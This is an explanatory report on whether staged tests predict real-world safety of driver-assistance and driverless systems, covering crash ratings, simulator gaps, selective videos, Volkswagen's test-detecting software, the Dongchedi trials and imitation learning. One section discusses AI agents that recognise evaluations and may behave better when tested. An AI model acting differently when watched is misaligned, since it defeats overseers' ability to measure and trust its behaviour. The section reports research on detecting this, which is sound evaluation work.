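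IIHS responded by asking regulators to require systems that work in the dark and by adding a night test. *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* reports that track runs during the test's development also showed much worse performance in the dark. In the first ratings, twelve vehicles earned only a basic score or no credit at night, and eight of them had earned one of the top two ratings by day. Track tests can therefore reveal this weakness when they are run in the dark, and the daytime rating was misleading because of the conditions the testers had chosen. Analysts could now check whether models with good night ratings hit fewer people on unlit roads than models with poor ones.

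The size of the overall benefit is still uncertain. The PARTS estimate of 9% is far below Cicchino's, as is the upper end of its interval, 14%. PARTS included cyclists and people on scooters, which would lower its estimate if some systems aren't designed to detect them. It also covered many more models and relied on a larger statistical adjustment. Crash severity doesn't explain the difference, because PARTS counted only pedestrian crashes with a possible injury or worse, and Cicchino found a slightly larger reduction for injury crashes than for all pedestrian crashes. Both studies support a benefit, but a regulator who used the higher figure to predict how many crashes a new requirement would prevent could overestimate the number by a factor of three.

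### Crash-test ratings and deaths

Consumer rating programmes have a longer record with crashworthiness, which is how well a car protects its occupants in a crash. IIHS's *About our tests* describes an analysis of 14 years of US crashes. The driver of a car rated good in the original frontal test was 46% less likely to die in a head-on crash with a similar vehicle than the driver of a car rated poor. In a later test, only a narrow part of the front on the driver's side hits the barrier. The driver of a car rated good in that test was 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash of any type than the driver of a car rated poor. The two figures don't show which test predicts better, because the second covers many crashes unlike the one in the test.

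Looking only at head-on crashes between similar vehicles removes much of the effect of exposure and weight. Some differences between drivers remain, such as age or seat-belt use, but a gap of 46% would be hard to explain by those differences.

Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, compared death rates across ratings in five such tests and estimated that better performance had saved nearly 50,000 lives since 1995. They acknowledge that carmakers were also responding to government standards over those years, so the ratings can't be credited with saving all of these lives.

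The success of crash ratings in predicting deaths doesn't automatically carry over to braking tests. A car's structure bends in much the same way by day and by night, whatever its software has recognised. AEB has to detect a danger before it can brake, and detection depends on light, weather, the target's appearance and the state of the sensors. Crash ratings predict deaths partly because they don't assess whether a crash will happen, which is the main question for an autonomous system.

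### Where the track differs from the road

In PARTS data, AEB was less effective at preventing rear-end crashes in bad weather or on wet roads, in the dark, on curves and at intersections. PARTS looked at these conditions one at a time, so some of the differences may overlap (wet roads are often also dark). Standard track tests are run on a dry, straight, well-lit track, so the differences all suggest that track scores are likely to overstate how well AEB works on the road.

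Test targets can make a system look safer or less safe than it is on the road. Even a well-tuned dummy imitates only a typical person, so a system that recognises it may still miss a real pedestrian who is wearing black, pushing a pram or crouching to pick something up. Conversely, a network trained on images of people may be slow to recognise a foam figure on a moving platform, and the car then fails the test even though it would respond correctly to a real person.

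The test dummy moves as programmed, while a real child may stop halfway or turn back, which makes the child's path harder to predict. But people also look up and jump clear, and drivers brake or swerve, so some encounters that would end in a collision on the track end harmlessly on the road. Manufacturers also know the test speeds in advance.

Laboratories usually test new cars with clean, correctly aligned sensors. The crash data cover cars up to eight years old, with dirty lenses and repaired bumpers. Field studies include the effect of these conditions but can't isolate it. A laboratory could measure it by repeating a test with a dirty or slightly misaligned sensor.

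Simulation adds further differences from real driving, because software has to imitate what the sensors would receive. A test that bypasses perception, as the Michigan team's did, can't reveal perception failures like those of pedestrian automatic emergency braking on unlit roads.

### Agreement on average and agreement on failures

Engineers call the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one the reality gap. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies that measured this gap or tried to reduce it. They write that it can mislead testers through *false confidence*, when the simulator misses failures that occur in the real system, and *false alarms*, when simulated failures don't occur in reality. They cite experiments in which only some of the failures found in simulation also occurred on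 the physical vehicle, and others in which different simulators gave different results for the same system.

A simulator can miss real failures and report false ones, yet still match reality on average. In a hypothetical example, a system fails 20 of 1,000 scenarios in simulation and 20 of the same 1,000 on the road, but only two scenarios fail in both. The failure rates are identical, and the results match in 964 scenarios. Yet the simulator has missed 18 of the 20 real failures, and engineers who rely on it will spend most of their time on 18 failures that don't happen on the road.

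A simulator and a real car can have similar overall failure rates but fail in different scenarios, and testers who compare only the totals can't detect this. The method that Zhao and colleagues propose for certifying a simulator compares failure rates, and the Michigan team tuned its traffic to match human crash rates. Such checks are relevant to estimating the overall crash rate, but a developer who wants to find and fix dangerous faults needs the simulator to fail in the same scenarios as the real car, and for the same reasons. To check that, the tester has to run matched scenarios in the simulator and with the real car, and report the share of real failures that the simulator reproduced.

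Published research seldom fully connects test results to results on the road. Of the 235 studies, 94% reported some kind of measurement or validation, but only 61 reported results from more than one of four areas: what the sensors perceive, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and whether the outcome is safe. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that even covering several areas doesn't show that a difference in one changes the test result. A more realistic camera image, for example, may not change whether the car brakes in time. Using real recordings or real hardware doesn't establish that a test predicts results on the road either, because the part that determines the outcome may still be simulated.

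Results from a daytime pedestrian test on the track could agree well with the average crash record, because most crashes that automatic emergency braking (AEB) can prevent happen in good light. But they would not show how well AEB works on unlit roads, where many pedestrian deaths occur.

### From driver assistance to driverless cars

Studies of automatic emergency braking (AEB) are only indirect evidence about driverless systems. AEB intervenes briefly in an emergency that a human driver has failed to handle, and if it does nothing, the driver is no worse off than in a car without it. A driverless system chooses its speed and route for the whole trip, can create emergencies of its own, and has nobody at the wheel when it fails. A braking test therefore covers much less of what a driverless system has to do than of what AEB has to do. The two may also have different weaknesses. AEB cameras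 have trouble in the dark, for example, but a car with lidar might not, because lidar provides its own light.

The study designs used for automatic emergency braking (AEB) also don't transfer well to driverless taxis. Because AEB was an optional extra for years, researchers could compare nearly identical cars with and without it. Driverless taxis have no such comparison group, so analysts have to build a benchmark for human drivers from police reports and mileage.

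As of October 2026, no published study appears to have compared several driverless systems' scores in independent staged tests with their crash rates on the road. One obstacle is the lack of mileage from operators other than Waymo. According to Carrier Management (2026), IIHS researchers identified 159 police-reportable crashes involving automated vehicles, of which 89 involved Waymo, 50 Cruise, 10 Zoox and 10 other companies. IIHS has called for improvements to the federal monitoring system.

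The other obstacle is the lack of independent test scores for systems with a road record. Waymo has a long road record, but it designed and ran the collision avoidance tests it passed. The Michigan team independently tested Autoware.Universe and a Tesla, but neither has a published crash rate from driverless service. Waymo's good results both in its tests and on the road are what one would expect if staged tests predict safety, but results from one company can't show that better scores go with lower crash rates.

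Waymo could start checking whether test results predict road results by itself, since it gives every software release the same tests. If it published each release's score and crash count, outsiders could check whether the better-scoring releases crashed less. But the comparison would detect only large differences. At Waymo's present rate, a release that drives 50 million miles would have about 34 injury crashes. A release twice as safe would have about 17, which is probably a large enough difference to notice, but one 20% safer would have about 27, and that difference could easily be chance. A comparison across several companies could include larger differences in safety, but it would require a common independent test and mileage data from every operator.

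## Who arranges the trial and who knows about it

Waymo designed, ran and reported the collision tests that its software passed. People who arrange a trial can choose the situation, repeat it until they get the result they want, and decide which runs to publish. Readers who see only the published runs may overestimate the system's safety, even if every run is genuine.

Suppose a system completes a demonstration half the time, and its maker films five attempts and shows only the best. The audience sees a success unless all five attempts fail, so the chance of seeing one is

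1 − (1 − 0.5)⁵ = 0.969, or about 97%

A maker that keeps filming until an attempt succeeds will eventually have a successful video to show, even if the system is poor. The video therefore barely helps a viewer tell a system that works 90% of the time from one that works 50% of the time. A single attempt, announced beforehand, would be better evidence, because the better system is much more likely to succeed on it.

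Selection can also produce long flawless demonstrations, which look more convincing than short ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a route has 30 manoeuvres and a car handles each one correctly 90% of the time. The car will complete the route without a mistake only about 4% of the time, but a crew that films 50 attempts has an almost 90% chance of recording at least one flawless drive.

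### Tesla's 2016 video

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving through streets in California. Its caption said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promoted the video as evidence that "Tesla drives itself". In July 2022 Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified about how the company had made the video, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash in 2018.

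KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, a Reuters report on the transcript, states that the car used a 3D map of a route chosen in advance, from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto. Drivers took control during test runs, and a car trying to park itself hit a fence in Tesla's car park. Elluswamy said the video did not show what Autopilot could do in the cars then on sale. Tesla had meant it to show what the company could build into the system.

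The video is therefore evidence that a specially prepared car could drive this route, but not of how reliably it could do so, because Tesla didn't say how many attempts it had made or how often drivers had intervened. Buyers also couldn't learn from the video what their own cars could do. According to The Drive's *Elon Musk Personally Oversaw Staged Tesla Autopilot Video*, Musk told staff that the publicity would present a future capability, but the text at the start of the video used the present tense.

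### Strengthening the side that the test hits

A maker that knows the test in advance can improve its score without improving safety elsewhere, even if the tester is independent and publishes every result. In the small overlap crash test that IIHS introduced in 2012, for example, the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a barrier at 40 mph. By 2016, 13 makers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating.

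IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that had good ratings in the same test on the driver's side. Only one would have earned a good rating on the passenger side. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the poor one, a Toyota RAV4, the maximum intrusion into the passenger's space was 13 inches more than on the driver's side. A visual inspection would not have revealed the weaker passenger protection in some of the other SUVs, which looked symmetrical with their bumper covers off.

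The makers had not cheated by starting with the driver's side. IIHS had encouraged this if it let them improve more vehicles quickly, since a car always has a driver but not always a passenger. The lower death rate in cars rated good shows that the driver-side rating was a valid guide to the driver's risk, but the rating didn't measure how well the car protected the front passenger.

Results from an older test, in which 40% of the car's front hits the barrier, support the view that makers were responding to what the laboratories measured. IIHS ran it on the passenger side of two of the SUVs, including the RAV4, and both did about as well as on the driver's side. Countries that drive on the left also use this test, but on the right side of the car, where the driver sits, so a maker that sells worldwide has a reason to strengthen both sides. The small overlap test gave makers no such reason,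 because only IIHS ran it.

IIHS later began rating passenger protection. AutoConnectedCar's *IIHS Increases Right Standards for Passengers in 2018 Vehicles* reports that 10 of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating and that none had a poor or marginal structure. These cars were newer than the SUVs and of a different type, so the comparison is only rough.

For an automated driving system, the equivalent of the untested side is any situation missing from the published list. A maker could tune its software for the child who comes from the near side in Euro NCAP's tests, or even train it on the test scenes, while doing little about children who come from the far side.

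### Software that recognised the test

Volkswagen's engineers programmed its cars to behave differently during official emissions tests. US regulators measured diesel emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers on which the car follows a published sequence of speeds. About 590,000 cars contained software that recognised this sequence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The cars met the limit for nitrogen oxides during a test, but on the road the software reduced the emission controls and they emitted up to 40 times the limit. The software's inputs included the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the regulator's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

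Around 2012, parts began to fail in some customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the software was leaving these cars in test mode on the road, which put more stress on the exhaust system. According to the statement of facts in the plea agreement, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, the engineers made the cars start in road mode and switch to test mode only when the software detected a test. They also improved the detection by checking whether anyone was turning the steering wheel, which stays still when a car is tested on rollers.

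Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by testing cars on the road. Further tests on rollers would only have confirmed the wrong result. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) had hired the researchers to measure emissions from three diesel cars with portable equipment. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* explains that the cars drove set routes in California and that two of them also went through laboratory tests on rollers. On the road, one Volkswagen exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

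These road tests were staged trials too, since the researchers chose the cars, routes and equipment. They succeeded because the software could not match them to the official test. A tester can therefore detect this kind of cheating without waiting for naturally occurring events, but needs trials that the system can't distinguish from ordinary use.

A car may pollute more on hills or in heavy traffic for innocent reasons, so the discrepancy alone did not prove cheating. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than 18 months while regulators asked increasingly specific questions and ran their own tests. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency told all carmakers it would add checks to find such software, as The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015) reports. A later settlement required Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with the same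 type of portable equipment.

A similar trick would be harder to detect in a driverless car. Portable equipment measures exhaust gases throughout a drive, so a few trips can reveal large excess emissions. But emergency braking is rare in ordinary driving, so an outside tester might need many thousands of miles to notice that a car brakes worse on the street than on the track.

### The Dongchedi trials

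In July 2025 Dongchedi, a Chinese car-information platform, published one of the largest independent trials of driver-assistance systems, which control the car while a human driver supervises. Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) describes the highway part, which took place on a real highway closed for the purpose, usually with other cars driving nearby. There were six scenarios:

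- the car ahead changes lane suddenly and reveals a stopped car;
- roadworks block the lane;
- roadworks force a merge at night, with a parked truck partly in the open lane;
- an unlit car stands across two lanes at night;
- a car joins the highway and cuts straight across to the left lane;
- a boar runs across the road.

The cars passed 44 of 183 highway runs (24%), according to ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi's ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025). In nine urban scenarios, 26 of the cars were tested and passed 103 of 233 runs (44%). No car passed everything. Electrek's headline figure of 216 crashes is 36 cars multiplied by six scenarios, and Electrek itself doubts it. The cars failed 139 highway runs.

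The 33 highway runs are missing because some cars were too badly damaged to continue and Dongchedi entered only each brand's best performer in some of the harder scenarios. A car's total therefore depends partly on which scenarios it faced, and the pass rates in those harder scenarios come from a stronger group of cars.

*Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* (Luo, 2025) reports that each car had one attempt at each scenario it faced. This kept Dongchedi from choosing the best or worst of several runs, but one run is weak evidence of how reliably a car handles a scenario. The Tesla Model 3 and Model X each passed five of the six highway scenarios. The Model X failed by driving into the roadworks, and the Model 3 failed by hitting the boar. Of the Aito cars, the M9 passed three of six and the M8 one of six. The cheaper M7 passed two of five,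 including the truck scenario that the M9 failed.

Chance could easily explain the differences among the Aito models, but it is less likely to explain Tesla's lead. If all 36 cars had the same 24% chance of passing each scenario, two or more of them would pass at least five of the six in fewer than one in 100 trials. The results therefore support the conclusion that most cars handled these situations badly and the two Teslas did unusually well, provided that Dongchedi treated the cars alike. They don't support a detailed ranking of the other cars.

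Bloggers complained that speeds and following distances differed between models, and some suspected that people had intervened in certain runs. Others alleged that something had blocked the sensors. Dongchedi replied that the conditions were standardised and that the results applied only to those scenarios. Its test driver often remarked that cars were following too closely. If the systems chose those distances, the differences were part of what the trial was meant to measure, but if the testers set them, the comparison was unfair. The speed, distance and control inputs recorded in each run would show whether the systems or the testers set the distances.

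Carmakers' reactions largely matched their results. Musk shared the video and said Tesla had achieved the top results in China. A GAC Toyota executive publicised that one of its models had passed seven of nine urban scenarios. The Harmony Intelligent Mobility Alliance, a group of Huawei-backed brands that includes Aito, declined to comment. An executive at Voyah, which had no car in the trial, said the tests had exposed weaknesses common to the industry and called for mandatory national standards.

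Dongchedi had faced a similar dispute in 2023 after testing electric and hybrid cars in extreme cold. According to the news agency 經濟通, several makers rejected the results, and one complaint was that testers had repeatedly opened car doors beforehand, which made the heating use more energy. Dongchedi again said that it had applied one standard to all. Makers would have had fewer grounds to object after seeing their results if Dongchedi had invited comments on a detailed protocol before the test and then published evidence that testers had followed it.

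The state broadcaster CCTV first presented the highway footage as a joint project with Dongchedi, then edited its post to remove its own name. The same day, an official at the Ministry of Public Security said that the systems on sale were not autonomous, that drivers remained responsible, and that regulation would become stricter. Xinhua's *Chinese police to tighten regulation of intelligent driving* (2025) does not present these remarks as a reply to the trial, and Chinese officials did not rule on the trial's method.

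In June 2026, China published a mandatory safety standard for such systems that takes effect in January 2027. About 40 companies, including Huawei, Xiaomi, BYD and Tesla, helped draft it, according to Soha's *Khoe bền, khoe công nghệ nhưng đây là danh sách từ ngữ*, a Vietnamese news report. A common standard reduces disputes over method, but companies that help write the requirements can try to keep difficult ones out.

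### Trials arranged by critics

Critics of a system also choose what to stage and what to show. The Dawn Project, a campaign group, has published videos in which Teslas running Full Self-Driving hit child-sized dummies. Its founder, Dan O'Dowd, runs a company that sells software to carmakers. After the group released the first video in 2022, Tesla demanded that it withdraw the video. Tesla enthusiasts questioned whether the software had been switched on and posted their own videos in which the car stopped.

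Neither set of videos shows how often the car would hit a child. If a system fails in one of every ten runs, a critic who stages 20 runs has an 88% chance of recording at least one collision, and a supporter will have plenty of successful runs to publish. Combining the two sets doesn't help, because nobody knows how many runs each side left out.

A hand-picked failure can still be more informative than a hand-picked success, because one valid collision disproves the claim that the car always stops for children, even if the critic left out many successful runs. Continuous footage of the screen and pedals, along with the car's own data, would settle most arguments about whether the software was on.

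The number of runs matters if the critic makes a claim about frequency. Suppose a group announces eight runs in advance and all eight end in a collision. The failure probability in that set-up is then at least 69%, with 95% confidence. If the group instead made 40 runs and published only the eight collisions, the observed failure rate is 20%. Even when every run is published, the results apply only to the chosen conditions. Mark Rober, an American YouTuber, compared Tesla's camera-based system with one that also used lidar. His tests included fog and heavy rain, where Electrek argues lidar has its greatest advantage. His comparison is relevant to driving in such weather but can't show which system is safer overall.

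A critic's motives are a reason to ask for complete records, but they don't justify ignoring the result. The ICCT's road tests also came from outside the industry, and they were persuasive because the researchers used calibrated equipment and compared the results with laboratory tests, and because regulators could retest the cars.

### Software agents that recognise an evaluation

Volkswagen's engineers had to write code to detect tests. Software agents, which use a language model for tasks such as programming or operating a computer, can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Their training text includes descriptions of evaluations, and artificial tasks often contain clues, such as invented company names or an obvious opportunity to break a rule. Agents sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested.

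Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best models did much better than chance, but not as well as people. The researchers asked directly, so the result doesn't show how often a model would consider the possibility of a test unprompted. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), an expert review, concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

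Recognising a test matters if it changes what the agent does. Suppose an agent breaks a safety rule in 2% of real tasks but in only 0.1% of the tests it recognises, and it recognises 80% of tests. The measured rate will be about 0.5%, a quarter of the true rate, and more tests of the same kind won't correct it. Counting the agent's remarks about being tested doesn't show how much recognition changes its behaviour, because it may recognise a test without writing so, or write so and behave as it would have anyway. A better check is to run the same task with and without the suspected clues and compare the agent's behaviour, as the West Virginia researchers compared results on the rollers with results on the road.

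Developers have also tried to build tests from records of real use. In 2025 OpenAI described a method that takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model write the next reply. The situation comes from a real user, so it contains fewer signs of a test. This works well for a single reply. In a longer task, as in the replay of a road crash, the record no longer shows what would have happened next once the new agent does something different, so the tester has to invent how a website or file system would respond. Such records also contain few examples of rare, dangerous requests.

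### Remedies and their limits

Independent testers have less reason to hide a system's failures, but they can have interests of their own. Dongchedi depends on an audience, and its videos had more than 9 million views on one platform by the end of July 2025. Makers can also prepare for a known test even when the tester is independent, as the small overlap results show. An outside tester may need the maker's help to read a car's data, which gives the maker some control over the investigation.

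A tester can make such preparation harder by publishing the type of scenario but keeping the exact speeds, positions and timing secret. Outsiders then can't check whether the tester picked values that favoured one car. One solution is to give a third party a sealed list of the values before the trial and publish it afterwards, though the next trial will need new values.

Random draws make it harder for a maker to prepare for only part of a list. Suppose a maker has tuned its software for 60% of the combinations on a long list, and the software fails on all the others. Five random draws would miss every weakness only 8% of the time. If the maker had tuned it for 95% of the combinations, five draws would miss every weakness 77% of the time, so finding rare weaknesses requires many more draws. Random draws also can't reveal a problem outside the list. For example, Volkswagen's cars would have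 passed any random selection of the official driving cycles.

Advance registration means publishing the scenarios, number of runs, pass criterion and rules for discarding a run before the trial starts. It prevents a tester from changing the criterion after seeing the results. ASEAN NCAP's *IVASA Evaluation Protocol for Intelligent Driving* (2026) does part of this for road tests by listing the scenarios and the points available for each, such as 16 out of 100 for stop-and-go traffic on a highway. But makers can practise the scenarios on a published list. A tester can limit this by registering the types of scenario and the method for randomly choosing their values, then choosing the values on the day of the trial. Makers can still practise, but this is harmless if the car on sale has the same software and the improvement extends beyond the test.

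Publishing every run shows how many attempts the tester made. In the example of five attempts at a 50% success rate, viewers would typically see two or three successes instead of one flawless video. But the tester must define a run in advance, or failures can be left out as "rehearsals" or "technical problems". A sensible rule is to count every run from the moment the system is switched on, and to report each human takeover and the reason for it.

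Even with all of these measures in place, a system that recognises the test could still pass. To detect this, testers need results from situations that look like ordinary use. An outside analyst could compare a driverless fleet's braking on the track with its braking in similar encounters recorded in service, but the operator chooses the streets and usually holds the recordings.

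## Why a policy trained by imitation fails outside its demonstrations

Developers also have to choose between staged and naturally occurring situations to train a system on. A policy is the rule, here usually a trained neural network, that maps what a system observes to what it does. In behaviour cloning, a developer records a person doing the task and trains the policy to copy them.

The recordings consist of pairs, such as a camera image and the steering angle the driver chose at that moment. During training, a program shows the network an image, compares the network's output with the driver's choice, and adjusts the network to reduce the loss, a number that measures the difference between the two. The developer then checks the policy on recordings held back from training.

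A low error on recordings of a human driver shows that the policy copies the driver well in situations the driver got into. The policy's steering errors don't affect the next image in a recording, because the driver was steering, but they do when the policy drives. If it steers slightly too far to the right, the car ends up closer to the kerb than the driver ever was. The policy has few or no examples of that view, so its next action is likely to be worse. This difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it encounters when it acts is called covariate shift.

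### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much damage this can do. Suppose a run has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean that the car is out of its lane. Let ε be the average chance per step that the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's, measured in the states the demonstrator visits. If J is the expected total cost of a run, then

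J(policy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

One factor of T arises because the policy has T chances to make a mistake, so it departs from the demonstrator in at most a fraction Tε of runs. The other arises because every step after a mistake may add 1 to the total loss.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound allows ten extra bad steps per run. A run of 100 steps lasts 20 seconds if the policy steers five times a second. The policy reaches the bound if all its mistakes fall on the first step, so that one run in ten goes wrong immediately and stays wrong for all 100 steps. If mistakes are equally likely at every step and the policy never recovers, the average is 4.9 bad steps, and doubling the run to 200 steps raises it to 18.8. If the policy always recovers immediately, the average is 0.1. The bound describes the worst case, and many policies do far better, but a developer can't tell from the error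 on the recordings which of these cases applies.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, observed this failure in two video games. In a kart race on a track floating in space, they trained a policy on a person's steering. Recording more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and seldom showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The policy trained to imitate it often got stuck against one, because the demonstrations never included that position.

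### DAgger

Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects training data in the states that the policy itself gets into:

1. The demonstrator drives, and the developer trains a policy on the recording.
2. The policy drives, and the developer records the states it reaches.
3. The demonstrator labels each of those states with the action they would have taken there.
4. The developer adds these pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole set.
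5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4 and keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

The demonstrator can also take some of the actions in early rounds, when the policy might otherwise often end up in states that a better policy would never reach. In the kart game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 pairs. The policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after fifteen.

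With enough rounds, the cost of the best policy satisfies

J(policy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + uTε′ + a constant

where ε′ is the lowest average error that any single policy could achieve over all the states collected. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If the demonstrator can always recover within a few steps, u stays small however long the run is, and the extra cost grows roughly in line with T. With u = 5 and the same figures as before, the main term is 0.5 instead of 10.

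If one wrong action can ruin the whole run, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for plain cloning. A driver can easily correct a car that is slightly off centre, but perhaps not one that has just pulled out in front of a lorry, so the guarantee is weakest for the most dangerous mistakes. Also, ε′ may be larger than ε, because the policy has to copy the demonstrator in more varied and awkward states.

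DAgger also requires letting a half-trained policy drive, which is harmless in a game but, for a car, has to be done in a simulator or with a safety driver. The demonstrator's job is difficult too, because people have to give quick control inputs without seeing them take effect, as Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) point out in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*.

### Coverage as a ratio

Coverage is the extent to which the demonstrations include the situations the policy will meet. Spencer and colleagues measure it by dividing the share of time the policy spends in each state by that state's share of the demonstrations. The largest of these ratios is C, so a low C means good coverage. The extra cost of plain cloning is at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε.

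Suppose the car is near the kerb in 0.1% of the recorded steps. A policy that chose the wrong action in all of those steps and the right action everywhere else would have an average error of only 0.001. If it spends 2% of its time near the kerb when it drives by itself, C is 20, and it will make an average of two mistakes per 100 steps instead of the 0.1 expected from its error on the recordings.

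If a set of staged demonstrations never shows the car near the kerb, the ratio divides by zero, C is infinite, and only the T²ε bound is left. Held-back recordings from the same sessions have the same gap, so testing on them won't reveal it, and recording more sessions of the same kind won't close it. The tester who left wide-gap cut-ins out of a weighted test had the same problem. Everyday recordings also contain few moments near the kerb, because competent drivers stay away from it, but a large collection will usually include some, which makes C high but finite.

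When C is finite, the policy can be improved without further demonstrations. Spencer and colleagues use a simulator to find the states the policy reaches, then retrain it with more weight on the demonstrations that resemble those states. The error then grows linearly with T, as with DAgger, but reweighting can't make up for missing demonstrations.

C is harder to measure than to define because it depends on the policy as well as the data. A developer can't calculate it before training, and it changes whenever the policy does. Camera images also never repeat exactly, so an analyst has to group similar states. A group called "near the kerb" may look well covered even though every example comes from a dry road.

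### Copying the wrong cue

A policy can also match the demonstrator's actions by responding to something that merely accompanies the right action, an error called *causal confusion*. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy can predict braking in the recordings almost perfectly from the light alone, but when the policy is driving, the light stays off until it brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A policy trained with the dashboard hidden has to use the view of the road and drives well.

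More information can make a policy worse. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who compared two policies in a realistic driving game and gave only one of them the car's recent path as an extra input.

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-back recordings (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
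| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The policy with more information predicted the demonstrator better but drove worse on every measure. The collision row is weak evidence by itself because the counts varied widely, but de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in controlled tests. When they displayed the previous action on the screen in the game Pong, the policy's error on held-out recordings fell, but it scored lower in the game.

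A policy trained by imitation can mistake the previous action for the cause of the next one, a common error that *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem. A driver who is braking now will probably still be braking a fraction of a second later, so a policy can predict most actions by repeating the last one. A policy that has learned to do this may keep braking after it brakes by mistake.

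Spencer and colleagues dispute that the problem is causal. In the experiments they examined, the recordings included everything the demonstrator's action depended on. With unlimited data covering every combination, cloning would find the right rule, so they regard the failure as covariate shift. On either account, the demonstrations have to include moments when following the cue would be wrong.

Staged demonstrations may be too uniform to show what the driver is braking for. Suppose a driver brakes in 500 staged runs, and in every run a child dummy slides out on a platform from behind the same white van. A policy that brakes for platforms or white vans will fit these recordings as well as one that brakes for children. Held-back runs from the same track can't distinguish the two policies, and the difference may appear only when a real child steps out from behind a hedge.

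However, a developer who controls the scene can also break the link by staging the van without a child and the child without a van, rather than hoping that everyday recordings contain enough of these exceptions. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to two simple control tasks. They set the starting state themselves and use the results to decide which inputs to hide from the policy.

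### When plain cloning is enough

The T²ε bound suggests that cloning is much worse than DAgger on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the gap is smaller than researchers had thought. Let ρ be the chance that the policy departs from the demonstrator at least once in a run. The extra cost is at most Tρ, which gives the older T²ε bound if ρ is allowed to be as large as Tε. Foster and colleagues instead bound ρ directly. Until the first disagreement, the policy and the demonstrator produce the same run, so ρ is the same whichever of them is driving. A developer can therefore limit ρ using only the demonstrator's recordings.

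For n recorded runs, they show that

extra cost ≤ 8R × ln(2M/δ) / n

where R is the largest possible total cost of a run, M the number of policies that training chooses among, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. The length of the run matters only through R. If every step can cost 1, R equals T and the extra cost grows linearly. If the only cost is 1 for a run that ends in a crash, R is 1 and length makes no difference.

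With a million candidate policies and runs of 100 steps, any of which can go wrong, about 14,000 recorded runs are enough to guarantee with 95% confidence that the learned policy takes at most one more bad step per run than the demonstrator. For runs of 200 steps, the same guarantee requires twice as many recorded runs, whereas the older analysis would have required four times as many.

The result requires four assumptions. Training must use the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving a low probability to what the demonstrator did. The same network must act at every step, so that M doesn't grow with the length of the run. The demonstrator must always act the same way in the same state, and the candidate policies must include the demonstrator's own rule. Foster and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, no interactive method, including DAgger, can do better across all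 sets of candidate policies, even when mistakes are easy to correct.

The last two assumptions may not hold for human drivers. Drivers don't always do the same thing in the same situation, and when demonstrators vary in this way, the number of runs needed can again grow with the square of T. They also respond to things that the car's sensors may not record, such as a shout from the pavement, in which case no candidate policy can match them exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies this case and finds that errors can be amplified even with the logarithmic loss. Better training methods reduce the amplification, but computationally efficient ones can do so only up to a limit.

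Foster and colleagues also tested their prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and longer runs did not make the cloned policies worse. The demonstrators were trained programs, which are likely to be more consistent than people.

### Why continuous control can be much worse

Counting disagreements makes sense when a policy chooses between a few options, such as stopping and going. But a steering angle can take any value, and an error of a hundredth of a degree counts as a disagreement. A cloned policy therefore disagrees in practically every run, so ρ is 1 and the bound is useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a policy can come ever closer to the demonstrator's actions without ever being likely to match them exactly. The outcome then depends on whether small deviations die out or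 grow.

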